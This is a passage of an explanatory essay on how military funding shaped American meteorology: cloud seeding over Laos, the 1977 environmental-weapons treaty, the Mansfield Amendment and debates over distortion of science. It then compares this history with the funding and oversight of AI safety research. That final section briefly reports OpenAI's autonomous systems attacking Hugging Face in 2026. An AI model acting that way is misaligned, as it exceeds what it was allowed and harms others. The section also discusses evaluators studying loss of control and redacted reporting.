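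In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 to ask for a treaty banning environmental weapons and any research to develop them. MacDonald supported the idea at a hearing in January 1974, arguing that countries that suspected one another of weather warfare might stop sharing the observations that all forecasts depend on. Pierre St. Amand, who had led the seeding team in India, disagreed and asked if it wasn't less cruel to stop soldiers with rain than to burn them with napalm.

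The Pentagon's secret briefing became public in May 1974, and in July the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold talks, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. Countries signed the treaty in Geneva on May 18, 1977, and it took effect on October 5, 1978. It now has 78 parties.

The treaty forbids its parties to attack one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometers, "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious harm to people, resources or property. The treaty allows such manipulation for peaceful purposes and, unlike the Senate's proposal, does not ban research.

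The treaty might not have stopped the seeding in Laos. Soyster said that in ideal conditions seeding affected an area up to 20 miles across (about 800 square kilometers), which might count as widespread. But the effect usually lasted half an hour, and the Pentagon could have argued that a little more rain in a monsoon did no damage that the treaty covers.

### Where else the concern came from

Scientists thought that people could change the global climate before military planners did. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide could warm the earth, but for a long time scientists lacked good measurements. Charles David Keeling began his record of carbon dioxide in the air during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists from dozens of countries coordinated their observations. Distillations describes such monitoring as a way for its funders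 to learn what was normal for the earth so that they could detect enemy activity. That may be true of some programs, but Keeling's backers included the civilian Weather Bureau and Revelle, whose interest in carbon dioxide came largely from the chemistry of the sea.

Fallout probably did more than any war plan to convince the public that people could contaminate the whole planet. Parents were worrying about strontium-90 in milk before NATO's planners took an interest in the Chilean earthquake. Fallout had a military source, but people were reacting to bombs that governments had exploded, while most plans for environmental warfare were secret. The American Institute of Physics notes that enough hints appeared in print for attentive readers to see climate control as a serious issue. Those readers were far fewer than the readers of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about the damage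 done by pesticides. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2015) credits Hamblin with showing that catastrophic environmentalism came "straight out of the military-industrial complex". Even if that were true of the fear of global catastrophe, smog and dirty rivers gave people reasons for concern that did not depend on military research.

Scientists moved easily between military and environmental work, and their models could be used for both. MacDonald served on the White House's Council on Environmental Quality after writing his essay, and RAND's model could show the effects of an ice-free Arctic whether an enemy or a warming climate had melted the ice. But the motives for the two kinds of work usually differed. NATO's planners wanted to know how much damage they could do to an enemy's environment, while environmentalists wanted to prevent such damage anywhere. The motives were most similar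 in Rapp's program, which studied accidental damage as well as attacks, though its purpose was to protect the United States.

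## What happened when defense money was restricted?

When Congress restricted the Defense Department's research in 1969, the department dropped only a small part of it. Atmospheric scientists had started moving to civilian patrons about ten years earlier. The restriction probably had a larger effect on what military managers felt able to support afterward.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress put the restriction in section 203 of the military authorization act for fiscal year 1970, which ran from July 1969 to June 1970. *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969) prohibits using that year's money for "any research project or study" without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It became law on November 19, 1969, while opponents of the Vietnam War were also protesting against military research on campuses.

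The Mansfield Amendment is named for Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who wanted to reduce the military's influence on academic science. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) calls it by a less common name, the Fulbright Amendment, after the Arkansas senator who introduced it. Mansfield said the Defense Department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected with its mission. According to Physics Today, officials answered that the figure covered all fairly basic research, and that much of this research served present or possible military needs.

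The strict test lasted less than a year. The House Armed Services Committee thought it endangered research that the military would need in five or ten years, and in May 1970 the House voted to drop it. On October 7, 1970, Congress adopted a much looser test that most meteorology could easily pass. It required only that research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation."

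### How the Pentagon reviewed its projects

In December 1969 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a review of all current research. Project managers had to state in writing each project's purpose and the military function it served. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited agencies for Congress, checked the results at Mansfield's request. Its June 1970 report, *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, found that the Pentagon had never told reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant. One senior official thought the Pentagon should not try to define the phrase.

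Each service therefore made up its own procedure. In the Navy, six officials judged each project in turn, and the last, the Chief of Naval Research, could overrule the rest. The Air Force used panels of specialists, then senior officers, then generals and a civilian deputy. ARPA asked only that a project have at least one possible military use. The results were:

| Organization | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Disqualified projects with 1970 money | 1970 money involved |
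|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 14 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 72 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The services disqualified 434 projects, about 6.5 percent. These projects involved $8.8 million in 1970 money, about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research. Three-quarters of that was for projects that already had their funding or for work in the military's own laboratories. The services canceled only the remaining $2.2 million in planned spending.

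Reviewers often disagreed. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that a field office had rejected. In general physics, the Navy's first reviewers would have dropped five projects, but the Chief of Naval Research dropped 47. In astronomy, the Air Force reinstated 73 of 88 rejected projects after an official pointed to possible uses in communications and surveillance.

Atmospheric science seems to have attracted less suspicion than some other subjects. The Air Force's top reviewers called for a second look at five fields, including nuclear physics and solid-earth science, but not at atmospheric science, perhaps because the Air Force's need to understand the weather was obvious.

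Some projects survived because their managers described them differently. The Navy had a special category for projects whose title or stated purpose failed the military relevance test but could be rewritten to pass it. Military officials also told GAO that the right phrases could make almost any project look relevant. The small number of cancellations is therefore good evidence that most of the work continued, but not that it had a clear military purpose.

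### Why the effect went further

The $8.8 million covers only one year, and the military usually paid for a project in installments. The 72 Air Force projects with 1970 funding had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more. One project on solar flares and radiation in space had cost about $2.3 million since 1953. The Air Force disqualified it along with almost all its other nuclear physics projects. It also dropped a study of migrating swans on Chesapeake Bay, meant to prevent collisions with aircraft, because reviewers thought only naturalists would benefit.

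Managers also used the test in ways the law did not require. The Air Force's research budget was already shrinking by much more than the value of its doubtful projects. Grant Hansen, the assistant secretary responsible for research, explained in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) that the Air Force used section 203 mainly to decide where to cut. The Air Force also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover. The amendment therefore made basic research easier to cut, but it did not cause most of these cuts.

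All the services started asking for a statement of military relevance with new proposals. Before 1969, an officer could support a good scientist and leave the possible uses vague. The Army, for example, had renewed one mathematics contract eight times with no sign that anyone had considered whether the Army needed the work. After the review, an officer who wanted to support a scientist had to give a military reason in writing.

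Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on the growth of small errors acknowledges Air Force funding. The National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science* asks, without answering, whether the Air Force would fund such work now, and whether any agency except the National Science Foundation (NSF) would. Lorenz's work was obviously relevant to forecasting, but his equations were a highly simplified picture of a heated fluid, and a cautious manager might well have preferred work more directly tied to forecasting.

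### How much had already moved

Military contracts were far larger than the Weather Bureau's research budget in 1950, but civilian agencies had taken on much larger roles by the time of the amendment. In July 1958 Congress directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support research on changing the weather. According to the NSF's *Weather and Climate Modification* (1965), the agency then became a major supporter of this research and helped coordinate the other agencies' programs. The military continued to study clouds and ways to clear fog.

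In February 1959 a committee from 14 universities and research institutions published a plan for a national institute that universities would run and NSF would pay for. Henry Houghton of MIT chaired the committee, and its staff included Roscoe Braham of the Thunderstorm Project. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary plans for NCAR* (1959) credits the idea to a National Academy of Sciences committee. The institute opened in Boulder, Colorado, in 1960 as the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR).

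NASA had taken over the TIROS weather satellite in 1959. In 1965, the Weather Bureau joined other Commerce Department agencies in a larger organization, which became part of the new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in 1970. *The Federal Plan for Meteorological Services and Supporting Research* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1967) lists a civilian, Robert White, as the coordinator of federal weather services and research. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a representative on the committee that worked with him.

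The spending figures are harder to compare. The National Academies acknowledge that each agency's exact spending on atmospheric research is difficult to determine. The first column below comes from their report and shows NSF's spending on atmospheric science in 1996 prices. The other columns are in the prices of the time and come, in order, from *Federal obligations for basic research, by detailed field of science and engineering*, *Federal obligations for basic research, by agency* and *Federal obligations to university and college performers for basic research, by agency*. All figures are in millions of dollars.

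| Year | NSF: atmospheric science (1996 prices) | All agencies: basic atmospheric research | Defense: basic research in all fields | Defense: basic research at universities, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 16.3 | – | – | – |
| 1959 | 53.9 | – | – | – |
| 1970 | – | 114.4 | 317.0 | 127.1 |
| 1971 | – | 121.8 | 322.1 | 129.9 |
| 1972 | 122 | 114.8 | 328.8 | 130.1 |
| 1973 | – | 133.9 | 306.7 | 114.7 |
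| 1974 | – | 138.5 | 302.9 | 106.3 |
| 1975 | – | 111.0 | 300.1 | 105.5 |

NSF's spending on atmospheric science more than tripled between 1958 and 1959. That increase made up more than a third of the growth from 1958 to 1972. If spending grew evenly after 1959, about 85 percent of the growth had occurred by 1969. NSF's $122 million equals between $32 million and $39 million in 1972 prices, or roughly 30 percent of all federal spending on basic atmospheric research.

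Some of NSF's later growth replaced military money. GAO noted that NSF's budget request for 1971 included an increase to help good projects that the Defense Department and similar agencies no longer supported. The National Science Foundation's *Twenty-First Annual Report for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 1971* (1972) acknowledges that part of the increase made up for support that other agencies had withdrawn. Scientists as a group therefore gained less than the growth in NSF's budget suggests.

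The Defense Department's spending on university research hardly changed until 1972, then fell by 19 percent in three years. Congress had relaxed the strict test almost two years before the fall began, so the test is unlikely to have caused it directly. Prices also rose by nearly 40 percent between 1970 and 1975, so the money bought about 40 percent less university research in 1975 than in 1970. Over the same years, Defense spending on basic research outside universities, including in its own laboratories, rose slightly before adjusting for inflation. By 1973 NSF was spending $327 million on basic research at universities, according to *Federal obligations for basic research in universities and colleges*, about three times as much as the Defense Department.

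These Defense figures cover every science, and atmospheric scientists may have done better or worse than average. Federal spending on basic atmospheric research rose by a fifth between 1970 and 1974, slightly less than prices did. It fell sharply in 1975, but the drop is probably less serious than it looks, because total spending on basic and applied atmospheric research rose that year. Agencies may have moved money to applied work or relabeled basic research as applied.

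### The Air Force's geophysicists

The Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD) continued research in most of its fields, but its work became more closely tied to particular military systems, such as weather satellites and missiles. In 1976 the Air Force separated GRD from the electronics laboratory it had been paired with since the 1940s and renamed it the Air Force Geophysics Laboratory. In 1990 the Air Force merged it with its weapons and rocket propulsion laboratories.

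In 1997 Liebowitz divided most of the organization's contributions into two areas, forecasting the conditions in which the military would operate and solving atmospheric problems for systems that detect and target an enemy. This purpose was much narrower than GRD's in the late 1940s.

It is hard to blame all of this on the amendment, which reinforced a change that new weapons had already started. From the mid-1950s GRD had shared its role in university geophysics with the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. In the 1960s it began studying the earth's shape and gravity because ballistic missiles needed more accurate targeting. Liebowitz also reports that GRD's main subjects had been in place since that decade.

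### Nile Blue

By contrast, Nile Blue, ARPA's program on the possible effects of climate change, grew after the amendment passed. ARPA's lenient approach helps explain how. The fear that a rival might change the climate gave the program a possible military use, even though its results were just as useful to civilians.

ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had reviewed its projects for military value in 1967 and 1968, before the law required it. GAO still questioned several ARPA projects in the social sciences, including a $9.6 million effort to develop computer methods, which it thought NSF might more appropriately support. The same argument applied to much of Nile Blue. When ARPA ended the program in 1976, its climate work passed to NSF.

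This was close to what Mansfield had wanted, but it took several years, and in the meantime ARPA did more than NSF to sustain RAND's climate model. If the Pentagon had applied the 1969 test strictly to ARPA, NSF might have had less to take over.

### The risk of a civilian patron

The move to civilian funding made university scientists less dependent on the military but more dependent on NSF. The National Academies warned that more scientists would probably turn to NSF for money because NASA and the Defense Department had reduced their basic atmospheric research. A civilian agency can also change its priorities, on its own or at a president's direction.

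In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle NCAR (SEJ, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*, 2026). A judge has since ruled against the plan, but Waldman reported in June that the damage might already be done (*A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, 2026). On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund filed what Heltzell counts as the second federal lawsuit to stop the closure (*Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*, 2026). The group argues that the administration has no authority to close the center (Clark, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*, 2026). NCAR still existed in November 2026, but *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), a petition by critics of the dismissal, says that the consortium that runs NCAR dismissed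 its director, Everette Joseph, whose last day was November 13. The petition also says that NCAR's research aircraft are out of use and that its supercomputing center in Wyoming may pass to another operator.

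## Who steered whom, the meteorologists or the military?

The military strongly influenced which parts of atmospheric science grew, but scientists usually chose the questions within them. Military patrons rarely affected which answers scientists accepted. The main exceptions came when an agency had a stake in one answer and also controlled the data.

This falls well short of the distortion thesis, which holds that military money turned a science away from the questions it would otherwise have pursued. Historians debated that thesis first for physics and then for the earth sciences.

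### The dispute over physics

The historian Paul Forman gave the best-known version of the thesis in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). He argued that military money changed the purpose and character of American physics after the Second World War by drawing most physicists into the search for more advanced weapons. He also thought they claimed "a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".

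Forman's case relied heavily on funding data. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, reviewed the figures in a lecture at MIT. The American budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. The military provided 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between.

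Both percentages count the AEC as military, which is reasonable because it built the bombs. But it also paid for most of the big accelerators physicists used to look for new particles, so a 98 percent share does not mean that 98 percent of academic physics was about weapons or devices. In 1948 the AEC's scientific advisers thought one very large accelerator would be enough for science, but the AEC built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. It wanted a supply of trained people it could call on. In 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support went to work for it.

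Stuart Leslie made an argument similar to Forman's in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford, writing that the technologies of the Cold War "defined what scientists and engineers studied, what they designed and built". *Science policy and the Cold War*, an Understanding Society blog post on the book, lists the new laboratories that universities ran with military money. One was MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defense and later gave up the powerful radars that David Atlas's group used to study clear air.

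The historian Daniel Kevles replied that "physics is what physicists do". He argued that every patron affects what scientists learn, so there is no undistorted physics to compare with the military kind. His *Cold war and hot physics* also describes how physics flourished and became more varied under defense patronage. Particle physics grew along with fields of more obvious military use, such as microelectronics.

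Kevles is right that nobody can observe how American physics would have developed without the Cold War. But if every patron has some influence, it is still worth asking what influence the military had. Doel reports that the historian John Krige criticized both Forman and Kevles. Krige thought that Forman had confused paying scientists with controlling them, and that Kevles had discarded the tools for studying what was special about the Cold War.

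*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, a 2006 article in the history journal *Isis*, tests Forman's thesis in physics, the field he wrote about. It follows Marlan Scully, a quantum optics physicist who worked on military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and each kind of work contributed to the other. Other physicists' papers show the same mixture. This is good evidence that device work did not entirely replace fundamental work, but weaker evidence about the balance between them, because Scully might have divided his time differently with another patron.

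Kaiser's own objection is that Forman explains too much by money alone. In the slides for his lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), he traces a less direct route from patronage to ideas. In the 1930s, American students of quantum mechanics had to discuss what the theory meant. By the 1950s most of them just practiced standard calculations. Kaiser compared graduate courses from the middle of that decade:

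| Type of course | Average number of students | Share of material on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 13 | 12.8% |
| Pragmatic | 39 | 2.6% |

He found no link between a department's style of teaching and where its students later got jobs, so employers' wishes do not explain the difference. Crowding explains it better, since calculations are easier than essays to teach and grade in a large class. Universities in western Europe, where enrollments grew less, kept the philosophy in their textbooks. Defense needs helped fill the classrooms, and professors adapted their teaching to the larger classes without needing orders from the military.

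### Which earth sciences grew

Doel argues that national security gave the earth sciences a "new intellectual map" (quoted in Distillations). It helped some fields, mostly physical ones, and reduced opportunities in others.

Military patrons also brought fields together. According to Doel, in *NBA History of Science Seminar*, the armed forces supported research on how parts of the environment, including the sea and the air, affect one another, because they wanted to know how the environment would affect future wars and weapons. A weather service with a small budget and a duty to warn farmers would have had less reason to pay for oceanography.

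But Doel warns against crediting the Cold War with everything that happened during it. Geophysicists looking for oil went on using methods from the 1920s and 1930s. M. King Hubbert, who developed the idea of peak oil while working at Shell, had no ties to the Pentagon.

The distortion thesis is hardest to test in fields, such as seismology, that were small before the military began funding them. The Defense Department began spending heavily on seismology in the late 1950s because a treaty limiting nuclear tests would be enforceable only if scientists could tell an explosion from an earthquake. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth concluded that seismologists still kept control of their discipline. Michael Aaron Dennis disagreed with how Barth framed the question. He argued that "there was no field to distort", because seismologists had always worked on practical problems such as finding oil or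 predicting earthquakes.

American meteorology before the war was also mostly practical, but it did have a research program that needed money, since Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed in 1904 that the weather could be calculated. This is a rough baseline of the kind Kevles said was missing. When the Navy paid for the first computer forecasts, it was funding work on a question that meteorologists had already asked.

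The baseline is less helpful for research on the upper atmosphere. A civilian patron seems much more likely to have eventually paid for computer forecasts than to have sent up hundreds of rockets to release chemicals.

### What the Navy's oceanographers learned and ignored

The most detailed case that military patronage harmed science comes from oceanography, where the Navy was the main American funder for decades. In *Science on a Mission* (2020), the historian Naomi Oreskes found that Navy money was both "enabling and constricting", and that it produced ignorance as well as knowledge.

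Military funding produced considerable knowledge. Submarine hunters had trouble using sonar in the layer of the ocean where water temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid for research on this layer. The research drew attention to the layer, which most scientists had overlooked, and led to an important model of how water circulates in the deep ocean. Navy surveys of the seafloor also supplied much of the evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates.

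Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), in their review of *Science on a Mission*, explain that secrecy held back the acceptance of plate tectonics because oceanographers could not discuss classified data with most other scientists. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing maps too coarse to reveal the exact measurements. Doel adds that frustration over classified depth data led Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp to draw the ocean floor as a landscape in the maps they began publishing in 1957.

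Marine biology was the most clearly neglected field. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, a small research submarine. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts that in 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using it to study giant squid. Sea life was not a priority for the Navy, which urgently wanted to know about the seafloor and the water its submarines moved through.

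This neglect later caused trouble for the oceanographers. Near the end of the Cold War, some of them proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud sounds across the sea. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so the travel time would reveal the average temperature along the path. Marine biologists and members of the public feared that the sounds would harm whales and other marine mammals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* reports that the opposition surprised the oceanographers and that they could not produce convincing evidence to answer it. They had spent decades on the physics of the sea and had few ties to marine biologists.

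Oreskes also argues that Navy patronage made oceanographers, with a few exceptions, slow to appreciate climate change. This claim is harder to judge, because Roger Revelle, one of the first to warn about carbon dioxide, had Navy support himself.

In the Navy's defense, no patron can pay for everything, and a scientist may find a question fascinating for its own sake while the Navy finds the answer useful. These points weaken any argument that useful research must be tainted, but they do less to explain away the neglect of marine biology. When one patron dominates a field, a scientist with an idea outside its interests has few other places to take it.

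Scientists' own accounts are an unreliable guide to how free they were. Oceanographers used to joke about making their proposals look more useful to the Navy than they were, but Oreskes thinks many of them later described projects with military origins as pure science. The scientists had not asked for the submersible *Alvin*, and it spent its first three years on military work, which most popular histories leave out. Many philosophers think scientists should be open about the values behind their work, but Watkins and Ohnesorge argue that this assumes scientists can describe those values accurately.

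Meteorologists' memories of generous officers and open-ended contracts require the same caution. The military's files do too, because Navy managers reworded some projects to pass the 1969 relevance test.

### Civilian leaders and military money

Computer forecasting fits the distortion thesis much less well. In the subtitle of *Research from the Boundary Layer*, Harper (2003) describes the field's early years as "Civilian Leadership, Military Funding". Scientists proposed the Princeton project, chose its methods and published the results openly.

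Even so, the civilian and military groups overlapped. Eos' *Kristine C. Harper* describes Harper's first book as a study of the connections between the armed forces, the Weather Bureau and academic meteorologists. Some people, such as Philip Thompson and Daniel Rex, were both military officers and meteorologists. When such people agreed on a project, it would be artificial to say that one side had steered the other.

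In weather control, by contrast, the government backed research that most meteorologists avoided, according to Harper. Forecasting and weather control were part of the same science, at about the same time, and had some of the same patrons. Meteorologists had more say in forecasting, partly because the patrons had to rely on them to know what was possible.

### Forecasts and smart highways

Herman tested the common claim that government disrupts the search for knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi had argued in the 1940s that science, like a market, organizes itself when left alone. Herman compared weather forecasting with road navigation systems for cars between the Second World War and the mid-1970s, when he thinks the American government had unusual power over research. The government consistently supported forecasting, but it supported the navigation systems only until 1971, when Congress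 withdrew the money.

Herman worked mainly from archival records, including those of the National Archives, presidential libraries, RAND, General Motors and the World Meteorological Organization. He found that government support largely determined which systems were built. With that support, forecasters got computers, radar and satellites. American laboratories stopped work on smart highways almost as soon as their funding ended, which he estimates delayed in-car navigation by nearly 30 years.

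But the government had less control over what researchers did with new technology. Herman compares science to many expeditions looking for the tallest mountain. A patron can send more of them to one range, which is what critics of government fear. It can also change the landscape by providing equipment that makes some discoveries easier, and Herman thinks this effect was larger. Radar and satellite data did not fit forecasters' methods, so forecasters spent years converting the data into a form they could use. Ideas from the abandoned highway projects also survived in other countries, and in farming and warehousing.

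Herman concludes that scholars have overstated how much government distorts science, because scientists soon find better uses for a poor investment. Weather satellites support this only in part. Computer models kept improving during the years when satellites did little for them, so the satellites did not slow that progress. But the growth of the field does not show whether the same money would have helped more if the government had spent it on something else.

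Herman also rates the military benefit of weather forecasting as minimal, though he notes that it varied by technology. That rating is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's spending on meteorology or its use of satellite pictures over Vietnam. He mostly treats the government as a single actor, which hides disagreements that mattered. In the dispute over strontium-90, for example, a Weather Bureau meteorologist could contradict an AEC commissioner partly because he worked for a different agency.

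More importantly, Herman's method can show what happened to research that someone started, but it is little help in identifying questions that nobody asked. A scientist who expects no one to pay for an idea may never write it up, so it leaves nothing like the reports and patents from a canceled highway project. Oreskes could document neglect in oceanography because some evidence survived, such as Aldrich's proposal and the later ignorance about whales. Without such evidence, a list of the questions meteorologists failed to ask would be guesswork.

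### Four kinds of influence

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "distortion" for several different things. Watkins and Ohnesorge find six kinds of influence in Oreskes's book, including effects on which instruments scientists build and which policies they support. Four broader kinds are enough to compare the weather programs, and each requires different evidence:

- **Which fields grow.** Budgets, jobs and equipment show this fairly directly.
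- **Which questions scientists ask.** The best evidence is who proposed a project, what the patron turned down, and what scientists were asking before the money arrived.
- **Which answers scientists accept.** This is the most serious kind, and the test is whether the patron's preferred answer survived better than the data justified.
- **Who may see the results.** Records of classification show what was secret, but the cost is harder to measure.

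The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Program | Fields | Questions | Answers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of weather officers | Strong | Some: the Army approved the syllabus | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Air Force weather radar | Strong | Some: flight safety came first | No clear effect | Some: a report on hail stayed secret for four years |
| Upper-atmosphere research | Strong | Strong: missiles and radio set priorities | No clear effect | Some |
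| Thunderstorm Project | Strong | Some: pilots' needs favored common storms | No clear effect | Little: the scientists published fully |
| Princeton computer forecasts | Strong | Little: scientists proposed the work | No clear effect | Little |
| Joint forecasting unit | Strong | Some: the services wanted upper-air forecasts | No clear effect | Little |
| Hurricane seeding | Strong | Some: the Navy had a device to test | Little: outside reviewers urged caution | Little |
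| Rainmaking over Laos | Little | Strong | Strong: the official estimate assumed that seeding worked | Strong |
| Fallout research | Strong | Strong: the AEC and Air Force needed to track debris | Some: an AEC commissioner defended a long stay aloft | Strong |
| Military weather satellites | Strong | Strong: spy cameras needed clear skies | No clear effect | Strong |
| Nile Blue | Some | Some: a rival might change the climate | No clear effect | Little after 1971 |

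Patrons had the most control over which questions scientists studied when they needed a particular product soon. The secret weather satellites were due within months, while the Navy paid the Princeton group for almost four years before the group produced a forecast.

What the military wanted had much less effect on scientists' findings when anyone could check those findings. Anyone could compare a computer forecast with the next day's weather, so a poor forecast was soon obvious, however much the Air Force wanted a good one. Outsiders had no comparable way to check claims about fallout in the stratosphere or rainfall over the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

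Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to know what weather research was for. *Understanding Society* recalls a protest against a supercomputing laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1968 or 1969. The demonstrators calmed down when they heard that the computer was for weather research. A rumor later spread on campus that the research was about changing the weather in Vietnam. The account gives no evidence that the rumor was true, but it was not absurd, because the United States was secretly seeding clouds there at the time.

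Civilian patrons could also narrow a science's range of research. Tornado research is the best-documented case of neglect in American meteorology before the 1950s. The Weather Bureau was mainly responsible for the neglect, and the Air Force did much to revive the subject.

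## How does this compare with AI companies and security agencies funding AI safety?

AI safety research has more kinds of patrons than American atmospheric science had in 1950, but the most important are the companies that build the AI systems. These companies hold most of the evidence about a hazard they create and would prefer to hear that it is small, as the AEC did with fallout. The Air Force had no reason to prefer a particular weather forecast, since a wrong one could only hurt it.

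### Who pays

The leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers and probably spend more on AI safety than anyone else. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the companies do not publish comparable budgets. Safety spending is also hard to define, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Companies pay some outsiders too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay every outside group that assesses its models, in money or free use of the models, though some groups decline. The payment never depends on the result, but a group may still hope for another contract.

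METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, which let it run their models without paying. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

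Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI more than safety, publishes more detail. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The grants total $47.8 million, about 96 percent of all donations for which Epoch AI gives a figure, and $22.7 million of that came in October 2026. The list leaves out small donations and gives no amounts for Epoch AI's work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. A foundation does not sell AI models, but a nonprofit that gets nearly all its donations from one foundation still has to think about what that foundation likes.

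Governments also make grants. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, so a grant from a government program can include company money.

The American military appears to be mostly a customer of AI companies. Air Street Press (2025), an investor's newsletter, reports that the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, which are not safety grants. In 1950 the Air Force influenced meteorologists by paying their universities directly, whereas today the Pentagon is more likely to influence safety researchers through the companies that employ them.

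### What the companies study

The best available evidence on research topics is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss and colleagues. It identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and compares the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

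The companies' research shifted toward work done before a model's release, especially alignment and testing, and away from problems that appear once people are using the model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

A patron protecting itself would probably leave some of these gaps. A paper on how a chatbot keeps people hooked could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that published it. But the study cannot show that the gaps exist for this reason. It counts only published papers, so it misses research that companies keep private. It also stops before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed what companies work on. Company researchers may also choose alignment because they think it matters most and because they have the models they need to study it. People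 were writing about how to control advanced AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, much as meteorologists had thought of calculating the weather long before the Navy paid for it.

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help make weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias therefore became a lower priority for a government funder at about the time it was also getting less attention in company research.

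### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators worked largely on the companies' terms. In 2025 they signed confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, which reviewed and approved what they published. The company said it checked for both accuracy and secrets. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including anything the evaluators discovered by using them.

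The companies promised more in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that they sought this control until at least October 5.

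Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Evaluators new to Anthropic get less freedom, because the company reviews and approves their reports while they learn how its models work. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, was one of the first of these new evaluators.

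METR's first big report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can matter. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

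Outside access also revealed a discrepancy. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a factor above two listed as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is tiny, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public received the firmer and more comforting version, and learned of the discrepancy only because an outsider had read both.

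OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and the groups' own announcements describe the work:

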